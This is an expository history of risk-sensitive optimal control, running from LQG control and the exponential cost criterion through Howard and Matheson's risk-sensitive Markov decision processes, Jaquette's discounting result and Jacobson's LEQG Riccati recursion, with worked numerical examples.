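# The history of risk-sensitive optimal control

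## Control under noise and the exponential cost criterion

Risk-sensitive optimal control minimises the expected exponential of a cost, whereas the standard theory minimises the expected cost. The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight, so the spread of the cost matters as well as its mean. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced the idea in 1972 for systems with finitely many states. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, extended the idea to linear systems with Gaussian noise. Peter Whittle worked on noisy measurements in the 1980s, and in 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle found a link with H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers to handle worst-case disturbances. In their survey *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, Biswas and Borkar (2023) name robust control and portfolio choice as the two classical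 applications.

All of this work modifies an older problem, the control of a noisy linear system at the least expected cost.

### Keeping a room at 20 degrees

Suppose that a heating controller has to hold a room at 20 °C and can change the heater setting once an hour. The state, x_t, is the number of degrees by which the room is above or below 20 at hour t. The control, u_t, is the temperature change that the controller orders for the coming hour. Wind, sunshine and open doors add a random change w_t, the noise, with mean zero and variance σ². The simplest model is

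x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.

Each hour, discomfort adds x_t² to the cost and heating or cooling effort adds u_t². Over T hours the total cost is C = Σ(x_t² + u_t²) + x_T², where the sum runs over the hours at which the controller acts. A policy is a rule for choosing the next control from the information available so far. Even under a fixed policy, C is a random variable because the weather is random.

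Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by working backwards from the end. Let V_t(x) be the lowest expected cost from hour t onwards when the state is x. At the end V_T(x) = x², and before that

V_t(x) = min over u of [x² + u² + E V_{t+1}(x + u + w)].

In the last hour the bracket equals x² + u² + (x + u)² + σ². Setting its derivative in u to zero gives u = −x/2 and a cost of 1.5x² + σ². The result is again a square plus a constant, so the same step works for the hour before, and so on back to the start. At every hour V_t(x) = P_t x² + b_t, with

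P_t = 1 + P_{t+1}/(1 + P_{t+1}),  u_t = −L_t x_t,  L_t = P_{t+1}/(1 + P_{t+1}).

P takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615 going backwards in time, and settles near 1.618. The feedback gain L, the fraction of the error that the controller is meant to remove in the next hour, is 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.615.

The noise affects only the constant term, which grows by σ²P_{t+1} at each backward step. For a room that starts 2 degrees too warm with three hours to go, doubling the size of the disturbances from σ = 1 to σ = 2 raises the lowest expected cost from 6.46 + 4.1 = 10.56 to 6.46 + 16.4 = 22.86. The first control is −1.23 degrees in both cases, because the optimal control rule does not depend on σ.

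### The LQG problem around 1970

The room is a one-variable case of linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG: linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, and the expected value of a quadratic cost to minimise. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, wrote a tutorial that shows the theory as it stood when the risk-sensitive work began. With a vector state, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, and an hourly cost x'Qx + u'Ru (the prime marks a transpose), the optimal control is u_t = −L_t x_t, where

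L_t = (R + B'P_{t+1}B)⁻¹B'P_{t+1}A,

P_t = Q + A'P_{t+1}A − A'P_{t+1}B(R + B'P_{t+1}B)⁻¹B'P_{t+1}A.

The second line is the Riccati equation, a recursion that runs backwards from the weight on the final state. Neither line contains the noise covariance, so a designer can compute every gain before the system starts. This was important in 1972, because dynamic programming for general stochastic problems needed more computer memory than anyone had.

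Athans also defended the quadratic penalty. Real plants are nonlinear, and a linear model is accurate only near the intended path. The first terms the model neglects are quadratic in the deviations, so a quadratic penalty tends to keep the plant where the model is accurate. He conceded that this works only on average, and that in a single run the noise may still carry the system far from that path.

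So far the controller has had access to the exact state. Usually it has only measurements with errors, here a thermometer reading y_t = x_t + v_t. The Kalman filter estimates the state from such readings. It first predicts the new state from the old estimate and the control, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the reading and the predicted reading. That fraction is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is poor. If the prediction is 1 degree too warm, the reading is 2 degrees too warm and both have the same error variance, the fraction is one half and the estimate is 1.5 degrees too warm.

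The optimal LQG controller then applies the old gain to this estimate, u_t = −L_t x̂_t. With three hours to go, the order is −0.615 × 1.5, or about −0.92 degrees. This is certainty equivalence, meaning that the optimal control under uncertainty is the known-state control applied to an estimate of the state. Athans noted that what control engineers called a separation theorem was essentially the same as what economists called a certainty equivalence principle.

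It took some time to define the principle exactly. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) traced it to the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil and objected to the common recipe of replacing every random quantity by its mean. The result of that recipe depends on how the model is written, because a random quantity a can also be written as b², and the mean of b² is generally not the square of the mean of b. Their definition starts from the control that would be best if all the noise were known, then averages that control over what the measurements leave uncertain. In the last hour of the heating problem, the best control would be −(x + w)/2 if x and the coming disturbance w were known. The average of w is zero and the average of x is the estimate x̂, so the averaged control is −x̂/2. The same cancellation happens in every discrete-time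 LQG problem, which is how they proved that LQG has the property.

Uncertainty still adds to the minimum expected cost, which Athans split into four parts, due to the present estimated deviation, the present uncertainty about it, future plant noise and future estimation errors. This split can help a buyer choose sensors. If most of the expected cost comes from plant noise such as the weather, a thermometer twice as accurate may reduce it by only a few per cent.

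### Equal means, different spread

Suppose that two heating controllers both have an expected daily cost of 10. Controller A costs 9 on half of all days and 11 on the other half. Controller B costs 5 on nine days out of ten and 55 on the tenth. The variance is 1 for A and 225 for B. A designer who minimises expected cost has no reason to prefer either, but most people who pay heating bills would have a preference. Teng, Wang and Gao (2026) motivate *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* with the same case of a building whose average energy use is good but whose bills are occasionally very large.

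Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call the use of expected cost the risk-neutral paradigm and contrast it with the worst-case paradigm, in which the designer assumes the most harmful disturbance within given bounds. For A and B, the worst-case paradigm compares 11 with 55 and ignores how rare the 55 is. Risk-averse criteria lie between these two paradigms. One can add a multiple of the variance to the mean, an approach with its own long history, or use an exponential of the cost.

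### The risk-sensitive cost

For a random cost C and a number θ other than zero, the risk-sensitive cost is

J = (2/θ) log E exp(θC/2).

The number θ is the risk parameter. If C is a sure amount c, then J = c, so J is the certain equivalent of C, the sure amount that a decision maker with this criterion values the same as the gamble. This is different from certainty equivalence, which is a property of LQG controllers. Howard and Matheson chose an exponential for reasons from utility theory.

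A series expansion shows what J measures. Write s for θ/2 and expand the exponential:

E exp(sC) = 1 + s E C + (s²/2) E C² + …

Taking the logarithm, with log(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + …, gives

log E exp(sC) = s E C + (s²/2)[E C² − (E C)²] + …

The square bracket is the variance. Dividing by s, which is the same as multiplying by 2/θ, yields

J = mean + (θ/4) variance + (θ²/24) κ₃ + (θ³/192) κ₄ + …

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of the cost. The third is positive when the cost has a long tail toward high values. The expansion holds near θ = 0 if the expectation is finite there. As θ tends to 0, J tends to the expected cost and the problem becomes risk-neutral. The criterion is risk-averse when θ is positive, because it penalizes variance, and risk-seeking when θ is negative, because it rewards variance.

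At θ = 0.02, controller A has J = 10.005 and controller B has J = 11.29. For B the terms of the series are 10 + 1.125 + 0.15 + 0.011, so variance accounts for nearly all of the difference. At θ = −0.02 the order reverses, and J is 9.995 for A and 9.01 for B. At θ = 0.2, however, B has J = 32.6, while the first two terms give only 21.25. The rare day with a cost of 55 now contributes most of the expectation, and as θ grows further, J approaches 55, the worst case. J is therefore close to the mean plus a small multiple of the variance only when θ is small. How small θ must be depends on the units of C, because θ multiplies a cost. Switching from euros to cents, for example, requires dividing θ by 100 to keep the same preferences.

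There is one family of costs for which the two-term formula is exact. Let C be Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Completing the square in the integral gives E exp(θC/2) = exp(θm/2 + θ²v/8), and therefore

J = m + (θ/4)v

for every θ, positive or negative. All cumulants of a Gaussian variable beyond the second are zero. The formula is a useful benchmark, but a quadratic cost can never be Gaussian, since it cannot be negative. It also has a much heavier upper tail.

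### Breakdown

Let C = x², with x a standard normal variable. The mean of C is 1 and its variance is 2. The expectation in J is the integral of the normal density times the exponential weight:

E exp(θx²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−(1 − θ)x²/2) dx = (1 − θ)^(−1/2), if θ < 1.

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 2/θ gives

J = −(1/θ) log(1 − θ) = 1 + θ/2 + θ²/3 + θ³/4 + …

| θ | J | mean + (θ/4) variance |
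|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 4.65 | 1.50 |
| 1 and above | infinite | 1.50 at θ = 1 |

At θ = 1 the growth of the weight exactly cancels the decay of the density, so the integrand is constant and the integral diverges. The cost still has mean 1 and variance 2, so the two-term approximation stays finite and does not reveal the divergence.

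In the last hour of the heating problem, a better controller cannot avoid the infinite cost. The final state is x + u + w, and the control u shifts the mean of its distribution but does not change the variance σ². The expectation of exp(θ(x + u + w)²/2) is therefore finite only if θσ² < 1, whatever u is. At or above θ = 1/σ², the breakdown point, every controller has infinite risk-sensitive cost. The breakdown point is 1 when σ = 1 and 0.25 when σ = 2, although the LQG gain is the same at both noise levels.

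The condition looks much the same in matrix form. The LEQG problem is the LQG problem with the expected exponential of the quadratic cost in place of its expected value. In *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, Shaiju and Petersen require R⁻¹ − θM to be positive definite at the final time, where M is the weight on the final state and R is a covariance matrix. The logarithm also appears in the matrix case. For a fixed linear controller over an unlimited horizon, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) gives the cost −(1/θ) log det(I − θPDD'), where D is the matrix through which the noise enters and P depends on the controller. With a single variable and PDD' = 1, this is the formula for x². The length of the task can also matter. In a continuous-time example in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012),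 once the risk parameter passes a critical value, an optimal control exists only for horizons below a certain limit.

The infinite cost comes entirely from the far tail of the Gaussian model, which gives some probability to a room being a thousand degrees too warm, though this never happens. Bounding x makes J finite, but J then depends on where the modeller puts the bound, which is usually the least known part of the model. At θ = 1, J is about 2.8 if x is cut off at ±5 and about 4.2 if it is cut off at ±10.

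### Notations

The founding papers write the same criterion in several ways. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems with an Exponential-of-Integral Performance Index*, minimise E[μ exp(μC/2)], and they state Jacobson's problem in that form too. The factor μ in front lets one minimise for either sign of μ. When μ is negative, exp(μC/2) falls as the cost C rises, and multiplying by μ gives an expression that rises with C. Howard and Matheson work with rewards, so a cost C is a reward of −C.

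| Author | Criterion | Risk-averse when | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and Matheson | maximise −(1/γ) log E exp(−γ × reward) | γ > 0 | θ = 2γ |
| Jacobson, as restated by Bensoussan and van Schuppen | minimise E[μ exp(μC/2)] | μ > 0 | θ = μ |
| Whittle | minimise −(2/θ_W) log E exp(−θ_W C/2) | θ_W < 0 | θ = −θ_W |
| Bensoussan and van Schuppen | minimise E[μ exp(μC/2)] | μ > 0 | θ = μ |

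Whittle's parameter, marked θ_W in the table, is the most likely to be misread because he used θ with the opposite sign. His risk-averse controllers have negative θ, and the breakdown point of the x² example is at −1 in his notation.

Sign and scaling conventions still vary. Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, put the factor ½ inside the quadratic cost and write (1/θ) log E exp(θC), so their θ is the same as in J but their values are half of J. Biswas and Borkar's γ is θ/2. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) presents Jacobson's controller but uses Whittle's sign convention, in which the parameter, here σ, is negative for risk aversion.

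## Howard and Matheson, 1972: risk aversion in Markov decision processes

Howard and Matheson published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* in 1972, a year before Jacobson's paper on linear systems. A Markov decision process has a finite number of states, and in each period the controller chooses an action. If the system is in state i and the controller chooses action k, the next state is j with probability p_ij^k, and the move earns a reward r_ij^k. The probabilities depend on the present state and action but not on how the system got there. The standard aim is to maximise the expected total reward. Howard and Matheson instead maximised the certain equivalent of the total reward.

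For a random reward R, the certain equivalent is −(1/α) log E exp(−αR), where α = θ/2.

### The delta property

The exponential utility function follows from an assumption about preferences called the delta property, which says that adding the same sum to every prize in a gamble adds that sum to its certain equivalent. At α = 0.1, a coin toss for 0 or 10 has a certain equivalent of 3.80. If the prizes become 100 and 110, the certain equivalent becomes 103.80. Most utility functions lack this property. With a square-root utility, the two certain equivalents are 2.50 and 104.94, so adding 100 to both prizes raises the value of the coin toss itself from 2.50 to 4.94, close to its mean of 5.

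To see why the delta property leaves so little choice, let u be a smooth utility function and consider an even chance of x + h or x − h, with h small. The expected utility is about u(x) + (h²/2)u''(x). If the certain equivalent is x − π, its utility is about u(x) − πu'(x). Equating the two gives

π = −(h²/2) u''(x)/u'(x).

Under the delta property, π must be the same at every x, so −u''/u' is a constant, α. If α = 0, the utility function is linear. Otherwise, u'' = −αu' has the solution exp(−αx), up to a constant and a scale factor that do not affect choices. Howard and Matheson wrote it as −(sgn α) exp(−αx), so that utility rises with reward whether α is positive or negative. Conversely, the exponential has the delta property because adding Δ to R multiplies exp(−αR) by exp(−αΔ) in every outcome.

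*Particle Value Functions* (2017) explains what the delta property means for a sequence of decisions. Suppose the controller can stop at any step and take a sure sum in place of the remaining rewards. With the delta property, this decision does not depend on how much reward the controller has already collected, so the present state is enough for choosing an action, as in the risk-neutral problem. With a square-root utility, the controller would also have to track the accumulated reward.

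The assumption is not very realistic psychologically. Many people would refuse a gamble for 10,000 euros when poor but accept it when rich, which the delta property rules out. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, say the exponential is popular mainly because it is mathematically tractable.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Fix the action in each state for now, and drop the index k. Let z_i(n) be the expected value of exp(−αR) when the system is in state i and R is the total reward over the remaining n periods. After a move to state j, the total is r_ij plus the reward of a process that starts in j with one period fewer. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so

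z_i(n+1) = Σ_j p_ij exp(−α r_ij) z_j(n),  z_i(0) = 1.

The certain equivalent is v_i(n) = −(1/α) log z_i(n). The reward enters the recursion for z_i(n) as a factor, whereas the risk-neutral recursion, v_i(n+1) = Σ_j p_ij (r_ij + v_j(n)), adds it.

The factors p_ij exp(−α r_ij) form a matrix Q. The recursion becomes z(n+1) = Qz(n), and after n periods z(n) is Qⁿ times a vector of ones. *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same matrix for costs and calls it the disutility matrix. The rows of Q generally do not sum to one, so its powers may grow or shrink.

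How fast they do so depends on the largest eigenvalue of Q, λ. The Perron–Frobenius theorem on nonnegative matrices guarantees that λ is positive and has an eigenvector w with only positive entries, provided that every state can reach every other. If the chain is also aperiodic, all the other eigenvalues are smaller than λ in absolute value. For large n, then, z_i(n) is close to a constant times λⁿw_i, and taking logarithms gives

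v_i(n) ≈ n g + v_i + constant,  g = −(1/α) log λ,  v_i = −(1/α) log w_i.

The number g is the certain equivalent gain. Over a long run, each further period is worth as much to the decision maker as receiving g for certain. The v_i are relative certain equivalents, which measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. A related eigenvalue problem appears in the ergodic control of diffusions, where time and state are continuous.

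*[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, a reader's summary of the article, suggests with a question mark that λ might be used to measure a person's attitude to risk. The formula allows this in principle. One would ask what guaranteed income per period the person would accept in place of a given process, then solve for α.

### Two chains with the same mean

Consider a system with two states, one with a reward of 0 per period and the other with a reward of 1. From either state, the system stays where it is with probability p and switches with probability 1 − p. It spends half of its time in each state, so the mean gain is 0.5 for every p between 0 and 1. With x = exp(−α), the matrix Q has the rows (p, 1 − p) and ((1 − p)x, px), and its largest eigenvalue is

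λ = ½[p(1 + x) + √(p²(1 + x)² − 4(2p − 1)x)].

When p = 0.5 and α = 1, this gives λ = 0.684 and a gain of 0.380. When p = 0.9, it gives λ = 0.906 and a gain of 0.098.

| Probability of staying | Mean gain | Variance of the total per period | Gain at α = 0.1 | Gain at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.499 | 0.486 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.393 | 0.098 |
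| 0.99 | 0.5 | 24.75 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

In every row, the reward in any single period is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the long run. The rows differ in how long bad periods persist. When the system switches state nearly every period, good and bad periods cancel, and the total hardly varies. When it tends to stay in the same state, one bad period is likely to be followed by many more. The criterion penalises this persistence because it applies to the total reward, not to each period separately.

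A simple bound explains the low gains at the bottom of the table. A system that starts in the zero-reward state stays there for n periods with probability pⁿ, and exp(−αR) equals 1 on that path. The eigenvalue λ is therefore at least p, and the gain is at most −(1/α) log p. At α = 1 and p = 0.9 the bound is 0.105, close to the exact gain of 0.098, so the low gain comes mostly from the chance of never leaving the zero-reward state.

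For small α, the gain is about the mean minus α/2 times the variance in the third column. At α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this matches the exact value to three decimals. At p = 0.99, the approximation gives −0.74, which can't be right because the rewards are never negative. A more persistent chain can therefore require a smaller α for the approximation to be accurate.

Risk seekers have the opposite preference. At α = −1, the gain is 0.620 for p = 0.5 and 0.902 for p = 0.9, because long lucky runs now contribute most.

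### Value iteration

Howard and Matheson gave one procedure for a fixed number of periods and another for an unlimited horizon, and demonstrated both on a simple example. A machine that is either working or broken can also illustrate them. A working machine earns 3 per period at full speed, with a 20 per cent chance of breaking down before the next period. At reduced speed it earns 2 and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down. A broken machine earns nothing and has an even chance of working again in the next period. Full speed has the higher long-run average, earning 2.14 per period compared with 1.82 at reduced speed.

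Value iteration works backwards from the last period, as in the heating problem. For a positive α the controller wants z to be small, so the recursion picks the action that gives the smallest value:

z_i(n+1) = min over k of Σ_j p_ij^k exp(−α r_ij^k) z_j(n).

Let α = 0.5. With one period left the future does not matter, and full speed earns 3 instead of 2. With two periods left, z is 0.223 for a working machine and 1 for a broken one in the period that follows. At full speed the new value is exp(−1.5) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.223) = 0.084, or a certain equivalent of 4.94. At reduced speed it is exp(−1) × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.223) = 0.096, or 4.68. Full speed is still better. The next steps go the same way:

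| Periods left | Working, full speed | Working, reduced speed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 4.68 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 6.40 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 7.56 | 7.76 | 3.28 |

The risk-averse operator runs the machine at reduced speed when three or more periods remain, because a breakdown could spoil several of them. In the last two periods, the operator switches to full speed because too few periods remain to protect. A risk-neutral operator would choose full speed throughout.

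### Policy iteration

Howard and Matheson looked for the stationary policy with the highest certain equivalent gain over an unlimited horizon. A stationary policy always takes the same action in a given state. Their method alternates between two steps.

To evaluate the current policy, one solves

exp(−α(g + v_i)) = Σ_j p_ij exp(−α(r_ij + v_j))

for the gain and the relative certain equivalents, with v = 0 in one chosen state. This is the eigenvalue equation for Q in other symbols. To improve the policy, one calculates for each state and each action k

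V_i^k = −(1/α) log Σ_j p_ij^k exp(−α(r_ij^k + v_j))

and switches to the action with the highest value. The procedure ends when no switch helps.

The initial policy runs the machine at full speed. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.559 and its gain is 1.164. Setting v = 0 for the broken machine gives v = 4.285 for the working one. In the working state, the test values are 5.449 for full speed and 5.646 for reduced speed, so the policy changes to reduced speed. A second evaluation gives a gain of 1.208 and v = 4.744 for the working machine. The test values are now 5.585 for full speed and 5.952 for reduced speed, so the policy stays the same. This is the best policy, found in two rounds, and value iteration also chose it with three or four periods left.

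The gain cannot fall in this procedure, for a reason that takes only two lines. Let w be the positive eigenvector of the old matrix Q, and let Q' be the matrix of the new policy. For positive α, an improvement means that Q'w is no larger than λw in any state and smaller in at least one. Multiply both sides by the positive left eigenvector y of Q':

λ' y·w = y·Q'w < λ y·w.

Hence λ' < λ, and the gain has risen. A finite problem has finitely many stationary policies, so the procedure must stop. When it does, every alternative policy satisfies the opposite inequality, so none has a higher gain.

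In a large problem, policy evaluation takes the most computation. It requires solving linear equations in the risk-neutral case and finding an eigenvalue in the risk-sensitive case. Modified policy iteration avoids exact evaluation by running a limited number of value-iteration steps under the current policy. Its convergence was already well understood for ordinary discounted and average-cost problems when Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023) proved it for the exponential criterion with finitely many states, in *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration in Risk Sensitive Exponential Cost*.

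### When some states are temporary

Howard and Matheson assumed that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy. Irreducible means the system can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic means its returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle. The machine satisfies both conditions at either speed.

Aperiodicity is the less important of the two conditions. If p = 0 in the two-state example, the system alternates between rewards of 0 and 1. The gain is still 0.5, but the difference between v_i(n) and 0.5n keeps oscillating. Biswas and Borkar state a later theorem for finite models that does not require aperiodicity. If all states can reach each other under every stationary policy, the eigenvalue equation has a solution for every nonzero α, and it yields an optimal stationary policy.

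Irreducibility is harder to drop. In the risk-neutral theory, states that the system visits only at the start do not affect the long-run average. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost in Finite Controlled Markov Chains*, gave a small example in which such states affect the risk-sensitive average. The example has states 0, 1 and 2, and the cost per period equals the state's number. Once in state 0, the system stays there. From state 2, it stays with probability ρ² and otherwise moves to 0. From state 1, the controller can either move the system to state 2 or take an action that keeps it in 1 with probability ρ and otherwise sends it to 0.

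Let ρ = 0.5 and α = 1. A system that starts in state 2 spends an average of only 1.33 periods there and then incurs no further cost. Yet its risk-sensitive average cost is 0.614 per period, not zero. The chance of still being in state 2 after n periods is 0.25ⁿ, but the exponential weight on that event is exp(2n). Their product is 1.85ⁿ, which grows without limit, and log 1.85 gives the average cost of 0.614. The best average cost is 0.307 from state 1 and 0 from state 0. The long-run average cost now depends on the starting state, although every policy leads to the same final state.

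This happens whenever α is above log 2, or about 0.693. Below that value the average cost is zero from every state, and the optimality equation works as usual. At exactly log 2 the average cost is still zero from every state, but the optimality equation has no solution.

The probability of 100 consecutive periods in state 2 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so an engineer seems to have little reason to care about such an event. Chawla (2000), in *Optimal Risk Sensitive Control of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out more generally that without irreducibility, extremely unlikely events can determine the average cost. Chawla still thought the case worth solving, because many real systems are not irreducible under every policy. One of the thesis's new assumptions was that the controller can reach the relevant states at finite expected cost, since under the exponential criterion the expected cost before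 a stopping time can be infinite even when the stopping time has a finite mean.

Later finite-state theory offers several replacements for the 1972 assumption. For a chain without control, Biswas and Borkar give an exact condition for the eigenvalue equation to have a solution whatever the costs are. The chain must have a single set of recurrent states and must enter it within a fixed number of steps from any starting point. The condition fails if the chain could stay outside this set for arbitrarily long, however unlikely that is. With control, the optimality equation also works for small α if there is one state that the system reaches within a bounded expected time under every stationary policy.

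For larger α, Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández kept this last condition and characterised the optimal cost as the lower limit of a family of functions. They also showed that the optimal average cost J* from a state x satisfies

J*(x) = min over a of max { J*(y) : p_xy(a) > 0 }.

For each action, the controller considers the worst possible next state, and it chooses the action whose worst state is least bad. In this equation, probabilities matter only in determining which next states are possible. In this respect, the expected-utility criterion has become a worst-case criterion.

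### Discounting and Jaquette's result

Many economic problems discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k periods ahead by βᵏ for some β below 1. In the risk-neutral theory this makes things easier, and a stationary policy is optimal. With the exponential criterion the total is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, so after the first period the exponent is −αβ(r₁ + βr₂ + …). This is the original problem with αβ in place of α. The recursion has to carry the coefficient along:

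z_i(α) = min over k of Σ_j p_ij^k exp(−α r_ij^k) z_j(αβ).

A decision maker with coefficient α today therefore plans with αβ for the next period, αβ² for the one after, and so on, approaching risk neutrality. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies exist but may change with time even if the rewards and probabilities do not.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through Jaquette's example, in which the decision maker chooses between two gambles every second period. Gamble F pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. Gamble G pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The means are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral person always takes F. Suppose the risk-aversion coefficient α is 1 and the discount factor β is ½. At the first choice, the certain equivalents are 0.67 for F and 1.10 for G, so G is better. Two periods later the coefficient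 has fallen to ¼, and the certain equivalents are 1.52 for F and 1.26 for G. F becomes the better choice once the coefficient falls below 0.456. The best policy is therefore to take G the first time and F every time after that. Its certain equivalent is 1.64, compared with 1.53 for always taking G and 1.21 for always taking F.

This policy is not time-consistent, because a person who starts afresh with α = 1 at the second choice will want G again, contrary to the original plan. Jaquette acknowledged that the formulation implies a non-sequential view of the decision process. Jaquette also proved that in a finite model the optimal policy is always stationary after some period, so the changes cannot go on indefinitely. Roughly, once the coefficient is tiny, the choice depends on the mean, with the variance breaking ties. Because the set of actions is finite, the choice then stops changing.

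One can keep the policy stationary by discounting differently. In the nested version, the controller takes the certain equivalent of next period's value with the full α, multiplies it by β and adds the present reward. The coefficient no longer shrinks, and in Jaquette's example always taking G is optimal, with a value of 1.40. Hansen and Sargent used this form for linear systems in 1995. For finite models, *Beyond Expectation* (2026) proves that policy iteration with the nested criterion never lowers the value in any state and converges for every value of the risk parameter. However, the nested version is a different preference, because it treats a gamble ten years away with as much caution as one today, apart from the discount on its value. Without discounting, the two versions are the same.

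Jaquette's declining caution makes sense if β reflects an interest rate, because a loss in the distant future is then a small loss in today's money. If β is instead the probability that the process continues for another period, the rewards need no discounting, and one can add a final state to the model and keep α fixed.

### Algorithms for the discounted problem

Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, turned the discounted problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state and showed that value iteration finds the lowest cost. For a general utility function, the larger state adds the accumulated cost and the current discount factor. An exponential utility function doesn't require the accumulated cost. The added variables are continuous, so a computer has to approximate them on a grid.

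In 2026, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues avoided the grid in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They used the fact that the coefficient only takes the values α, αβ, αβ² and so on, so an algorithm can go through this list and stop when the remaining costs are too small to matter. They assume costs between 0 and some maximum c̄ and minimise E exp(αC). Minimising this expectation with a positive α penalises spread, so positive values are risk-averse, although they call them risk-seeking.

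Their value iteration has three steps:

1. Choose a number of periods N. From period N onwards the discounted cost is at most βᴺc̄/(1 − β), so use exp(αβᴺc̄/(1 − β)) as the value of every state at that point.
2. Work backwards through the periods i = N − 1, …, 0. In each state, choose the action that minimises exp(αβⁱc) times the expected value in the next period.
3. Follow these actions for the first N periods, and then any fixed rule.

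The last step allows any rule at all because the remaining costs are so heavily discounted. For positive α the error is at most

exp(αc̄/(1 − β)) × [exp(αβᴺc̄/(1 − β)) − 1],

and solving for N gives a stopping rule. Take β = 0.9, c̄ = 1 and α = 0.1. An error of at most 0.01 requires 54 periods, and an error of at most 0.001 requires 76. Each further decimal adds about 22 periods, so N grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. These errors are in E exp(αC). In units of cost they are up to 1/α times as large, here 0.1 and 0.01. More risk aversion makes the task longer, and at α = 1 the first tolerance requires 161 periods.

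The same calculation can also be written as a linear programme, with one variable for each state, coefficient and stage of the iteration. Zhang and colleagues prove that its solution gives the same values as value iteration. Their third method is a truncated policy iteration. Its value estimates never rise between rounds and converge to the optimum, although the policies need not improve in every round.

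N is a worst-case bound, and the optimal policy may stop changing much earlier. In Jaquette's example, it changes only once. How the three methods compare in practice is still unknown, because Zhang and colleagues left numerical experiments to future work. They also say that, to their knowledge, Bäuerle and Rieder's algorithms are the only earlier ones for this problem, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list numerical methods by Hau and co-authors from 2023. A comparison would also have to include those.

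## Jacobson, 1973: linear systems with exponential quadratic cost

Howard and Matheson's methods require a finite number of states, but states such as temperature and position vary continuously. Jacobson, at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, solved the LEQG problem in discrete and continuous time for a controller that always has exact measurements of the state.

In discrete time, the dynamics x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t and the quadratic cost C are the same as in the LQG problem. The noise w_t has covariance W and is independent across time steps, and Q_T weights the final state.

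### Integrating over the noise

Dynamic programming works here as it does for Markov decision processes. Let V_t(x) be the lowest risk-sensitive cost from step t onwards. Then

V_t(x) = min over u of [x'Qx + u'Ru + (2/θ) log E exp(θV_{t+1}(Ax + Bu + w)/2)].

Suppose that V_{t+1}(x) = x'Πx + c, which is true at the final time with Π = Q_T and c = 0. The only new task is to take the expectation over w. With a single state variable, write m = Ax + Bu for the predicted next state. The expectation is an integral over w of an exponential, and its exponent is

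θΠ(m + w)²/2 − w²/(2W).

The first part comes from the cost and the second from the Gaussian density. If θWΠ < 1, the exponent is a downward parabola in w. The integral of the exponential of such a parabola is the exponential of its highest value, times a factor that depends only on its width. This gives

E exp(θΠ(m + w)²/2) = (1 − θWΠ)^(−1/2) exp(θΠ̃m²/2),  Π̃ = Π/(1 − θWΠ).

If θWΠ ≥ 1, the integral is infinite. Otherwise the noise has two effects. It replaces Π by Π̃, which is larger than Π when θ is positive, and it adds the constant −(1/θ) log(1 − θWΠ) to the cost. With several state variables, the replacement is

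Π̃ = (Π⁻¹ − θW)⁻¹,

the constant is −(1/θ) log det(I − θWΠ), and W⁻¹ − θΠ must be positive definite.

What remains is to minimise x'Qx + u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'Π̃(Ax + Bu) over u. This is the LQG step with Π̃ in place of P_{t+1}, so u_t = −L_t x_t with

L_t = (R + B'Π̃B)⁻¹B'Π̃A,

Π_t = Q + A'Π̃A − A'Π̃B(R + B'Π̃B)⁻¹B'Π̃A.

V_t is again a quadratic plus a constant, and the recursion can continue. Shaiju and Petersen use a more compact form of the same Riccati equation, which for this cost reads

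Π_t = Q + A'(Π_{t+1}⁻¹ + BR⁻¹B' − θW)⁻¹A.

The term BR⁻¹B' measures how far the controller can move the state for a given control penalty. The noise term appears beside it with the opposite sign, so for positive θ, noise acts like a loss of control authority.

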